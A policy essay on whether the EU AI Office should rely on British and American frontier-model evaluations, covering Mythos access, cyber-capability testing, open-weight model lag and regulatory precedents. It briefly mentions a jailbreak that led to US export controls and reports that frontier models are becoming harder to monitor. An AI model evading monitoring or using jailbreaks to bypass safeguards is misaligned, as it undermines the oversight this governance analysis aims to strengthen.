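- The findings reach Brussels in time and in enough detail. AISI wrote in December 2025 that it had so far shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, and CAISI has stopped publishing its research.
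- AISI and CAISI test for the risks that European law tells the AI Office to control.
- Their results hold for the version that Europeans use, and the AI Office can check them well enough to defend a decision based on them.
- A second, European test would find too little to justify the money and the specialists it would take up.
- Giving more governments access to a model really does make a leak more likely.
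- Developers stay open with AISI even when they know that a regulator will read what it finds. The more AISI tells the AI Office, the more reason a developer has to show AISI less.

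## The case for a European testing capacity

People who want the EU to test frontier models itself think a regulator should not depend on so many conditions it cannot control. They usually appeal to digital sovereignty, a phrase that covers several different claims. Some are arguments for a European institute, while others are arguments only for better-trained officials or for giving European banks and power companies access to a model.

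### What sovereignty means here

The most direct argument for a European testing capacity is that a regulator must be able to justify its own decisions. In November 2026 three non-profit groups, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders together with Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, two members of the European Parliament. According to Uuk, they complained that the law's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including evaluation results. Their concern was with companies, but officials who cannot check OpenAI's tests of a model would have the same problem with tests by the UK's AISI.

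Martino Lena adds that providers still partly use their own criteria to define "frontier" and "compliance", so she regards access to models as only a first step. To meet this concern, the AI Office needs people who can examine an experiment in detail and rerun parts of it, which requires much less than a full laboratory.

Dependence may also expose a regulator to pressure. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French liberal member of the European Parliament, told Schaefer in May that Europe could not claim "strategic autonomy" if Washington decided which models it might see. The same worry applies to test results. If the AI Office needed CAISI's data to pursue an American company, the US government could withhold the data during a trade dispute without threatening anyone. This risk is hypothetical, and the public evidence so far concerns access to models rather than test results.

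Henna Virkkunen takes a softer line. At a conference this autumn, she promised that the EU would keep enforcing its rules and seeking a global agreement despite American resistance. She also called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. She seems to think that sovereignty requires the EU to make the decisions but allows others to do some of the testing.

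Cybersecurity officials have a more practical concern, which is that a model good at finding software flaws will find them in European software too. Claudia Plattner heads the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency. In April she told POLITICO that the possible arrival of such tools on the open market had profound implications for national and European security and sovereignty, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Sandro Gozi, another French liberal in the Parliament, told Schaefer that Europe cannot rely on private companies or foreign decisions "to understand and protect its own critical vulnerabilities". Paul Timmers, a professor at KU Leuven and former Commission official, pointed to banks that run on ageing software. The top American banks had access to Anthropic's Mythos model by then.

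A British test report would not help those banks much. It might show that a model can break into a practice network, but the banks need to know which of their own systems it can break into. This is a strong argument for giving European defenders access to the models, but a weaker one for a European evaluator, because a bank searching its own code for flaws is not assessing whether Anthropic has complied with the AI Act.

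The argument about expertise concerns the longer term. People learn to judge evaluations by running them, so a regulator that only reads other people's reports will remain poor at judging them. In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the European Commission notes that most of the leading external evaluators are outside the EU and calls it "a matter of urgency" to have some of that expertise within the EU.

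The AI Office still needs to build much more capacity. It had more than 125 staff in April, but only about 40 people work in its AI safety unit, according to a New York Times report that Uuk summarises. AISI's technical staff is more than twice the size of that unit. The Decoder reports that the AI Office has rigid pay scales and hires so slowly that candidates take other jobs. AISI, by contrast, can pay above the standard rates. Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, has said that enforcement of the Act is "not on the level" he would like.

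Supporters of reliance cite this weakness as a reason to leave testing to AISI. But the AI Office will remain what Harry Law called "an unknown quantity" until it, or somebody working for it, has tested a model. A European institute that trained new specialists would also add, slowly, to the few hundred now available.

### Five months of asking for Mythos

Advocates of European testing most often cite the case of Mythos. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic shared the preview version with 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations, letting them find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. AISI had already published its assessment when POLITICO asked officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about the model, soon after the April announcement. Only the BSI had opened talks with Anthropic, and it had learned something about how the model works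 but had not been able to test it. ENISA would not say whether it was in contact with the company. The AI Office was talking to Anthropic under the Code of Practice but did not say whether the talks covered Mythos.

Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the AI Act, told POLITICO that the law did not help because Anthropic had not put the model on the market. The law might still apply, according to The Decoder, because EU guidelines say a company's internal use of a model can count as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a service offered in the EU or affects people's rights there. In any case, the Commission could not enforce the rules before August.

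On 11 May Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman for digital affairs, said that the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times. He also welcomed OpenAI's offer to share GPT-5.5 Cyber, its model for security work, but could not yet say whether the model would go to ENISA, the AI Office or the Commission's digital department, or how they would keep it safe. He avoided a Bloomberg journalist's question about whether the Commission had requested Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic refused a formal request or just let the talks continue.

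Anthropic told the Commission at the end of May that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). American export restrictions then intervened. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", as quoted in MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

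ENISA got access to Mythos 5, the preview's successor, in September. Regnier announced on the 10th that the agency was testing it and credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had promised the access three months earlier and was not yet giving ENISA the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

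The delay is good evidence that the EU had no dependable way to get access to a dangerous model. It is less clear that a European testing institute would have shortened the delay, since the BSI had technical staff and still got only conversations. The access also went to an agency that does not enforce the AI Act.

The AI Office has since pressed for information and sought deeper access of its own. Uuk writes that the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. For its January workshop on embedded evaluation, the European Commission is asking whether outside evaluators should see training data, incident records and models that a company uses only internally. Hungary has proposed going further by putting EU safety teams inside the laboratories.

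### What the Commission and outside experts propose

The Commission presented its action plan on 7 July, while ENISA was still waiting. The plan's main proposal for testing is an "EU evaluation capacity for AI models", which must cover cybersecurity and is due in 2027. The Commission will issue a call to set it up, drawing on member states' experience. France launched INESIA, an institute for AI evaluation and safety, in early 2025, and Spain has an AI supervisory agency, AESIA.

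Developers who follow the Code of Practice need outside evaluators, and the Commission wants the new body to offer them "a European choice". The body would not regulate or certify models. Its results would reach the AI Office because the Code requires providers to pass on any external evaluation reports they have. Its evaluators would also warn of emerging risks in cybersecurity, biotechnology and other fields.

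As described, the new capacity is closer to a European METR than to a European AISI, because its work would come largely from companies that need an evaluation. A company that preferred METR or AISI could presumably keep using them. The plan's section on the capacity gives no budget or staff numbers, so it is hard to tell whether the Commission has in mind ten people or two hundred.

Two other measures, both due by the end of 2026, concern the use of AI for defence. The Commission and ENISA are to write a "Blueprint" on how developers can give European organisations access to models with strong hacking abilities. It would include emergency measures in case a company or a foreign government cuts off that access, but impose no new obligations on developers. The Commission will also explore whether member states could buy access together.

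ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, are to build a secure testing platform. Participants would bring their own access to a model, pay their own costs and test how well the model protects realistic copies of their systems. The Commission notes that this work needs "different skills and resources" from evaluating a model under the AI Act. The AI Office may therefore learn less from ENISA's months with Mythos 5 than one might expect.

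An American response, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission announces new action plan*, accepts that the measures could reduce European reliance on the United States and China. But it cautions that developers might have to go through several inconsistent evaluation processes if the measures diverged too far from what partner countries are doing.

The Expert Forum on Frontier AI, which the AI Office brought together in April, looked at the wider problem of access. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* (2026) summarises the views of more than 100 participants. They thought less advanced models were an imperfect substitute for frontier ones and that the next one or two years could be decisive. They wanted Europe to use its market size, regulatory strength and industrial base as leverage, and to work with trusted partners in the same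 position. The findings are not official Commission policy.

The other group worked independently of the EU institutions and published *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* in September 2026. The economist Monika Schnitzer convened the group's senior council, whose members include the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion and the former competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager. Daniel Privitera, founder of the Berlin AI non-profit KIRA, edited the paper. In April he had told POLITICO that Europe had no plan for securing access to frontier AI.

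The strategy concentrates on guaranteed access to foreign models because building European ones would cost too much. It estimates the cost at roughly €800 billion over the first three years, according to Nič (2026), in *Evropa a špičková AI*. It also sets a target for Europe of 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year*. The Centre for Future Generations' *The Geopolitics of AGI* estimates Europe's current share at about 5%. A co-author of the strategy presented it to the AI Board on 18 November.

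Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative in the European Parliament, would probably approve of the emphasis on computing. She told the Parliament in July that Europe's dependency was mainly on the infrastructure behind AI models (Euronews, 2026). But building more data centres or a European rival to Claude would not by itself give Europe people who can evaluate American models.

### Testers without models

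Even an institute with excellent staff and realistic practice networks needs developers to give it models to test. No frontier laboratory has its headquarters in the EU, as The Record notes. European testers would have to ask the same American companies as AISI does for access, but with a shorter track record and closer ties to a regulator that can fine those companies. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, which is sympathetic to European alternatives, calls full technological sovereignty "neither achievable nor a practical policy goal".

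Since August, the Commission has been able to demand access to models under Article 92, a power that AISI lacks. This largely answers the objection for models already on sale in Europe, provided that the Commission has competent people to evaluate them. It could appoint the new evaluation body to do the work.

The reply is much weaker for unreleased models, because technology companies dispute that the rules apply before launch. A fine also can't get regulators a model that the US government has forbidden a company to share. Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos 5 well before the new powers took effect, so the fact that ENISA got access about five weeks after they did is little evidence that the powers secured it.

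The size of the European market gives the Commission another kind of leverage, because a developer that wants European customers has good reason to accept European conditions. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, adds that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips. But it thinks geopolitical sensitivities and partners' worries about spreading powerful AI systems limit the use of either source of leverage.

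Europe's market size would have given the Commission little influence over Anthropic in April anyway, because the company was withholding Mythos from the general public everywhere and had few European sales to lose. Keeping a popular model off the market to force its developer to cooperate would also hurt European users. The threat is more credible when the Commission wants something modest, such as a few weeks of testing on a product the company is about to sell.

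A third possibility is that governments gain access by having testers. In *Getting frontier access*, Grimm argues that European AI institutes could act as go-betweens for their governments and the American companies. Germany's National Security Council had announced an AI Security Institute the day before he wrote. The history of the UK's AISI supports his argument. According to The Decoder, AISI won early access by running useful tests and hiring respected researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

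Euronews reports that the leading companies favoured AISI because it was not a regulator, so a German institute with no power to impose fines might get access to models more easily than the AI Office does. But the institute would risk losing that advantage if it passed its findings to the AI Office.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

European testers can work on open-weight models without anyone's consent. The usefulness of that work depends on how far those models lag behind closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the hacking abilities of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of closed models released earlier. It put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

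AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks in skills such as cryptography and finding flaws in websites, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was new. AISI gives these results less weight because it has fewer practice networks than short tasks.

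AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to bring out their full ability. It also warns against applying the results beyond hacking, so a European team could not use these figures to judge, for example, how closely open models match closed ones in biology.

A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. AISI found that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every five months. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind can complete tasks only about 40 to 60% as long as the leading models can. The gap in the summer was probably wider, because the newest closed models were well above that trend. AISI's comparison matched the open models with closed ones from February or earlier. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen, and AISI does not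 assume that open models will repeat them on the same schedule.

The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It beat GLM-5.2 but stayed far behind the leading closed models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*. In one test, which used 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites, Kimi K3 failed at the hardest levels. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

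European testers could use open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 to practise elicitation, build their own test networks and check their methods against AISI's published scores. They would also be studying a real danger, since nobody can monitor how people use downloaded copies. But they could not have learned what Mythos could do by testing GLM-5.2, and they would learn nothing about the filters that Anthropic or OpenAI puts around a closed model sold in Europe.

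## The case for shared testing and conditional reliance

A third group of policymakers and researchers would combine the two approaches. The AI Office would use British and American results under conditions it set in advance, keep enough skilled staff to check those results, and agree with allied governments on who tests what.

In the invented AISI report, a model broke into a practice network in six out of ten attempts. Under this arrangement, officials from the AI Office would already have visited AISI and learned how it builds such networks and counts successes. AISI would send the records of the ten runs with its report, and the AI Office would then repeat the test on the version sold in Europe, again with the filters off. Ten runs would be enough to catch a large error, because a model that really succeeds 60% of the time has only about a 1% chance of succeeding two or fewer times in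 ten. A few good engineers could probably repeat the test in days, whereas designing the network and learning how to get the model's best performance might have taken AISI months.

The AI Office could use the time it saved to run tests that nobody else runs. AISI might concentrate on network attacks, CAISI on weapons for which it can draw on classified knowledge, and a European body on risks that matter under European law but get less attention elsewhere.

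Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Ahead*, examined the British half of this idea. They found that the AI Office and AISI have overlapping mandates, and they described four levels of engagement: collaboration, coordination, communication and separation. The two bodies might run some tests together, divide up others, only share results for a third group, and keep some tasks, most obviously enforcement, entirely separate. The brief came out 17 months before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules on models, and developers now have more reason to worry that what they show AISI will be used in an enforcement case.

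### What the existing partnerships commit anyone to

The AI Office already meets AISI and CAISI in an international network, launched in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the mission statement, which Canada's industry ministry (ISED) published as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), members "plan to work towards" common practices for testing, and this "may include" joint exercises and sharing the results of domestic evaluations, "as appropriate". The statement therefore does not commit members to sharing their results, even alarming ones.

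In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the change reflected the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year.

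The emphasis on measurement helps European officials, who can rely on a foreign test more easily if everyone measures in the same way. But the founders had also planned shared approaches to interpreting tests, which would be more useful to a regulator deciding how much risk is too much. The new name suggests that shared interpretation is no longer the priority.

The network finished its first guidance on good practice in time for a meeting in Seoul in 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes advice for outside evaluators on choosing a test's purpose, improving elicitation, keeping logs, and making results comparable. Comparability depends on details such as the settings used to run the model and the criteria for scoring its answers. The members still have to agree on further advice about AI agents, which the most worrying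 hacking tests examine.

Alongside the guidance, two members published papers that bear on reliance. Canada's institute argued for being as open as possible about a test's purpose and methods, while withholding dangerous biological or cyber material and details of how to bypass safeguards. France's INESIA advised evaluators with limited resources to start from the decision a test should inform and ask which results would change it. If AISI follows that advice, it will design its tests around British decisions, so the AI Office would need a say before testing starts.

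The network has also given European officials some practice in joint testing. The AI Office contributed to the network's third joint exercise, on agents, according to the European Commission.

Britain has supplemented the network with agreements of its own. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), announced on 13 October, the two countries' institutes will hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and share sensitive reports through Five Eyes channels where appropriate. The two governments hope to encourage recognition of good security practices through compatible standards, but the announcement does not commit either country to accept the other's test results.

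Norway's agreement is looser. On 12 November, British and Norwegian ministers committed to "explore" several kinds of cooperation, including sharing good practice in testing between AISI and its Norwegian counterpart, AI Norway. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that it creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law, and makes the cooperation subject to available resources. A memorandum with Australia, signed in May, likewise describes what the two countries "aim to" do (Australian Government, 2026).

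Britain's statement with Germany is closer to the AI Office's concerns. The two governments plan to share good practice in evaluation and align their research priorities. The German minister, Karsten Wildberger, says in the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security* that the cooperation reflects the powers EU law gives to the AI Office. A German institute could therefore become a useful intermediary, though the statement does not provide for Germany to pass British findings to the AI Office. France and Germany announced a partnership on AI safety and development in July, according to MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026).

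The EU's own link with Britain is newer. At their summit on 20 November 2026, the two sides agreed to strengthen cooperation on AI and promote its safe development before Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. They also intend to launch a Digital Partnership early next year, covering subjects from AI to digital wallets and online safety, according to Edwicker (2026), in *FAQ*, a summary for the campaign group Best for Britain. Shepherd (2026), in *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders*, reports that AI safety could be among the subjects and that the partnership's structure is not yet settled. The leaders want to cooperate on technology "while safeguarding our regulatory autonomy", an aim that fits reliance much better than recognition.

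Under the food agreement from the same summit, Britain will keep its food rules in line with the EU's as they change. In return, exporters will no longer need costly health certificates, and border officials will no longer make extensive physical checks. The EU can give up those checks because both sides will apply the same rules. By contrast, Britain has no counterpart to the AI Act that it could keep in line with the EU's rules, and the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) describes Britain's approach to AI as lighter-touch. The British government published separate explanations of the food, carbon-trading and youth agreements, but the Cabinet Office's *UK/EU Summit 2026* (2026) lists none for the Digital Partnership.

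Existing EU partnerships suggest what to expect. In the Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025), the participants "intend to" collaborate on spreading AI through industries such as healthcare and manufacturing by exchanging policy approaches. The closest model for testing is probably the AI Office's November 2024 arrangement with Singapore's AI safety institute. It covers information exchange and research on evaluating advanced AI, according to *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety*, from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI). The AI Office does not appear to have a similar public arrangement with AISI.

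So none of these texts obliges AISI or CAISI to send test results to the AI Office. The EU and Britain do have a binding treaty, in force since May 2021, on how each must protect classified information the other sends. It would cover a classified AISI finding, but Britain would still choose whether to send it, and the Commission could not pass it on without British consent. Developers have the firmest duty to hand over test results, because the Commission has the power to demand information from them.

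### How medicine regulators rely on one another

Few countries have the resources to assess every drug and inspect every factory themselves, so medicines regulators have long used each other's work. The World Health Organization set out principles for doing so in *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021). A regulator that relies on another's assessment gives it significant weight but stays responsible for its own decision. It should explain publicly when and how it relies on others, choose partners for their competence, and confirm that the product it is considering is the one its partner assessed.

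The WHO applies these ideas in its collaborative registration procedure. Its assessors examine a medicine, such as a treatment for HIV, and inspect the factory. If the manufacturer agrees, the WHO sends its unpublished reports to national authorities that have promised to keep them confidential. These authorities aim to decide within 90 days and can still refuse the medicine. The WHO also tells them about important later changes to the product. Authorities with few assessors have approved medicines much faster this way than through their usual procedures. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many countries relied on the WHO's emergency listing to authorise vaccines instead of reviewing all the trial data themselves.

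Manufacturers must submit a detailed file before they can sell a medicine, and regulators around the world largely agree on what a good trial looks like. AI evaluators have no agreed test standards, and developers often decide what to show them. It is also harder to confirm that two authorities are looking at the same AI product, because a developer can change a model's filters overnight, whereas a tablet approved in one country can be chemically identical to one sold in another.

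The EU and the United States went further with medicine factories. In 1998 they agreed in principle to accept each other's inspections, but the plan never took full effect because the regulators did not finish establishing that their systems were equivalent. They tried again in 2014, when staff from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began observing European inspectorates' audits of one another. European officials assessed the FDA in turn.

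A revised agreement took effect in November 2017. The FDA initially accepted the inspectorates of only eight of the 28 member states and added the others as it finished assessing them, the last in July 2019. Since then, each side has been able to use the other's inspection reports instead of sending its own inspectors, which frees them to visit factories in countries such as India and China. European importers also no longer have to retest each batch of covered medicines made in American factories. Both sides kept the right to inspect a factory themselves.

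The assessments took five years, longer than governments have been testing frontier models. They were possible because inspectors on both sides had detailed written rules on good manufacturing and the legal power to enter factories. AISI and CAISI have no such rules and need a developer's permission for access.

The exchange was also mutual, in that the FDA gave European regulators access partly because it wanted to use their inspections. The AI Office, however, has few test results of its own to offer. This is a good reason to build some European testing capacity even if the aim is to rely on others, because AISI would gain more from a partner that could do part of the testing.

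### What changed after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes

An agreement between Europe's aviation agency, EASA, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets each largely rely on the other's approval of a new aircraft. The authority in the manufacturer's country examines the design in detail, and the other concentrates on selected points. EASA approved the Boeing 737 MAX this way in March 2017, a few weeks after the FAA.

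The aircraft had new flight-control software, MCAS, which could push the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS more powerful late in development and did not fully explain the change to the FAA, which had left much of the approval work to Boeing employees. The European approval therefore relied on the American one, which relied on information from Boeing. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

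EASA grounded the aircraft on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA did, and refused to let the FAA alone approve Boeing's repairs. Its engineers reviewed the flight controls well beyond MCAS, and its pilots flew their own tests in September 2020. EASA let the aircraft return in January 2021, about ten weeks after the FAA, with some additional requirements. For example, it allowed pilots to switch off a false stall warning that might distract them. EASA also said it would examine later Boeing designs more closely, but it stayed in the agreement with the FAA.

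Like the FAA, AISI learns much of what it knows about a product from the company that makes it. A developer that misdescribed the version it supplied could mislead AISI and, through AISI, the AI Office.

But EASA could change course because it already had engineers and test pilots, who kept their skills by approving European aircraft. The AI Office has no comparable everyday work to keep evaluators in practice. EASA also had unmistakable evidence that something was wrong. If a model helped someone plan a cyberattack, investigators might never learn that it had been involved, so the AI Office cannot count on learning from accidents when to trust its partners less.

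### American assurances before European judges

Companies may freely send personal data from the EU to another country if the Commission has found that the country protects it adequately. The Commission has made that finding for the United States three times.

In 2000 the Commission accepted Safe Harbour, a scheme under which American companies declared that they followed certain privacy principles. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems challenged the transfer of his Facebook data. In October 2015 the Court of Justice struck down the Commission's decision to accept the scheme. It held that protection must be "essentially equivalent" to that in the EU, and that the Commission had not established that American law provided it.

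The Commission tried again in 2016 with Privacy Shield, this time with written assurances from senior American officials and an ombudsperson in the State Department to handle Europeans' complaints about surveillance. In July 2020 the court struck down Privacy Shield as well, because American law did not limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary and the ombudsperson could not give binding orders to the intelligence services. The judgment took effect at once, so more than 5,000 participating companies needed another legal basis for their transfers.

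The present framework dates from 2023 and depends on an executive order by President Biden that limits surveillance and provides for a special review court within the executive branch. A president can revoke an executive order without Congress's approval. The EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025 against a challenge by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, who then appealed. The court judged American law as it stood when the Commission made its decision, but noted that the Commission must keep monitoring that law and act if the protection weakens.

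These cases are an imperfect guide to AI testing. Data transfers affect individuals' fundamental rights, and the Commission's finding has direct legal effect, which makes the finding closer to recognition than to reliance. A court would have much less reason to examine the whole American system if the AI Office treated a CAISI report as one piece of evidence among several. The judges would still ask what the Commission had checked for itself, as they did twice with privacy, and a partner's assurance of good practice would not be enough. The sudden end of Privacy Shield also shows the risk of basing every case on the same foreign source.

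### Conditions for relying on an AI test

These precedents suggest that a regulator should rely on a partner's AI test only if it has already assessed the partner, gets the underlying evidence, requires notice of changes, and keeps the right to test again.

The AI Office could assess AISI without a developer's consent. Both bodies could run the same tasks on an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, for which AISI has already published scores, and investigate any large difference. European officials could then watch AISI test a closed model, if the developer agreed. The AI Office could accept AISI's work on hacking before deciding about biology or manipulation, much as the FDA accepted the European inspectorates in stages.

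Such an assessment would also answer a complaint from British industry. *Protecting Sovereignty Through Partnership* (2026), by the trade association techUK, argues that the EU's push for technological sovereignty risks treating nationality as a stand-in for trust. techUK's members would benefit from a more open policy, but the point is fair about evaluators, because a competent British team can be more trustworthy than an inexperienced European one. The assessment should still cover a government's interests as well as its evaluators' skill, and CAISI's duty to resist foreign regulation is relevant to those interests.

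To rely on a particular result, the AI Office would need full details of the set-up and records of each run. AISI may have promised the developer to keep some of these confidential. AISI could ask for permission to share them in its next access agreements, or the AI Office could demand them from the developer. European officials could read the most dangerous material at AISI's offices without taking copies, in keeping with the Canadian institute's advice on selective disclosure.

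Developers need a reason to let regulators see this evidence. The WHO's procedure depends on the manufacturer's consent, which manufacturers have reason to give because they want another country to approve their product. An AI developer gains much less by letting AISI share its records with a regulator. The AI Office could offer an incentive by dropping its own version of a test whenever the developer authorised AISI to share a complete record. This would save the developer time, but that might not outweigh the fear of a fine.

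Regulators would need notice of changes to both the model and the evaluator. A new version, filter or set of tools can make an old result irrelevant, so reliance should lapse until someone shows that the changed system is comparable to the one tested. AISI should also tell the AI Office when it changes its methods or loses access to a developer's models, as happened for 17 days this autumn. Otherwise officials in Brussels might take the lack of a warning to mean that AISI had tested a model and found nothing alarming.

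The AI Office already has the right to retest models on the European market, but it needs staff to run the tests. It should randomly select some results to check, because checking only suspicious ones would miss an evaluator that consistently underestimated models' capabilities. The Office's legal power to test models before release is in doubt, so at that stage it might have to ask the developer to let a European observer join AISI's testing.

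None of the current partnerships provides for all of this. The EU-UK Digital Partnership is a natural place to start, and a non-binding arrangement would be enough for joint exercises and exchanges of methods. If the AI Office wants to use AISI's confidential records in a case, it will need to agree firmer terms before the first dispute, covering who may read the records and whether a court may see them.

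Supporters of full reliance could object that these conditions would take too long to meet, as they did for medicine factories. Delay is a serious problem when a model may be obsolete within a year, so the AI Office could start with one kind of risk and treat other foreign results as warnings in the meantime. Advocates of a European institute object that people good enough to check AISI's tests could run their own. Checking does take much the same judgement, but it takes far fewer people, and a European team running its own tests would still have to persuade developers to give it early access.

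Britain might accept these terms, since it is already making looser agreements with several European countries. The United States probably would not, at least for now, because CAISI has little reason to let a foreign regulator audit its work on American companies, and Europe has few test results to offer in exchange. If the United States declines, the AI Office could still use a CAISI finding to question a company or choose its own next test, but it should not let the finding replace that test.

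## Whether American politics lets the tests continue and reach Europe

Every plan for using British or American results assumes that AISI and CAISI will keep testing new models and can tell Europeans what they find. Both depend on the US government. During 2026 it became much keener on testing frontier models, and it also began to decide which other governments could get early access to them.

### How Washington came to want the first look

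President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute days later, and in April 2024 the institute signed an agreement with its British counterpart. According to AISI, the two would test models jointly, exchange research and staff, and share access to models. The EU got a narrower agreement that same month, when the AI Office and the American institute agreed on a "dialogue" for exchanging scientific information on subjects such as benchmarks.

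Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. That June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute CAISI and complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI kept testing models under its voluntary agreements with developers, and the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) gave it a leading role in evaluating frontier models for national security risks. Its attitude to other governments changed more, because it now had a duty to protect American technology from their regulation.

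The US government's interest in testing grew again in 2026, with CAISI's new agreements in May and the classified benchmarking process in June. On 29 September AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, agreeing to a set of voluntary commitments. Trump signed an executive order the same day telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI". Six of the companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

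These deadlines concern companies' internal practices and give no foreign government a right to see a test. Europe might still benefit indirectly. If the new auditors evaluate models as well as management, a company that follows the Code of Practice would have to give the auditors' evaluation reports to the AI Office.

### Export restrictions and a "voluntary" list

TNW reports that in June 2026 the US government temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, cutting off foreign users. Fable 5 was Anthropic's first publicly released Mythos-class model. The government was worried about a jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for all users, although it thought the problem was at most a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to coverage accompanying IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds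 access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

The US government lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July, after Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered officials more early access to its models. That offer helped Anthropic get its foreign customers back.

This was harsher than anything that happened to AISI in the autumn. An institute that loses pre-deployment testing can still open an account after launch and test the public product, but an export restriction can take away that account too. It would also take the model off the European market, leaving the AI Office with less to regulate. People in the United States could still use the model against Europeans.

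On 17 July CNBC reported that the White House was deciding which organisations got new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies had previously chosen the members of their early-access programmes, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials now had to approve the lists under a government programme called Gold Eagle. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed.

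The sources' version is easier to believe because the government had shut down the company's foreign business for weeks in June. A company that has just been through that will think hard before refusing a government request. But the approval system did not exclude Britain at first. AISI tested Mythos 5 with its filters off about a week after CNBC's report, while ENISA was still waiting for the model.

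### Six weeks in the autumn

In April, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before it came out on 1 September.

The Financial Times, which broke the story, said that no major model had previously launched without going through the institute, and that comparable American organisations got access. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access, and Anthropic gave no public reason. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic restricted the model at launch to a group of American organisations and wrote that it was working with the US government to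 add domestic and international partners.

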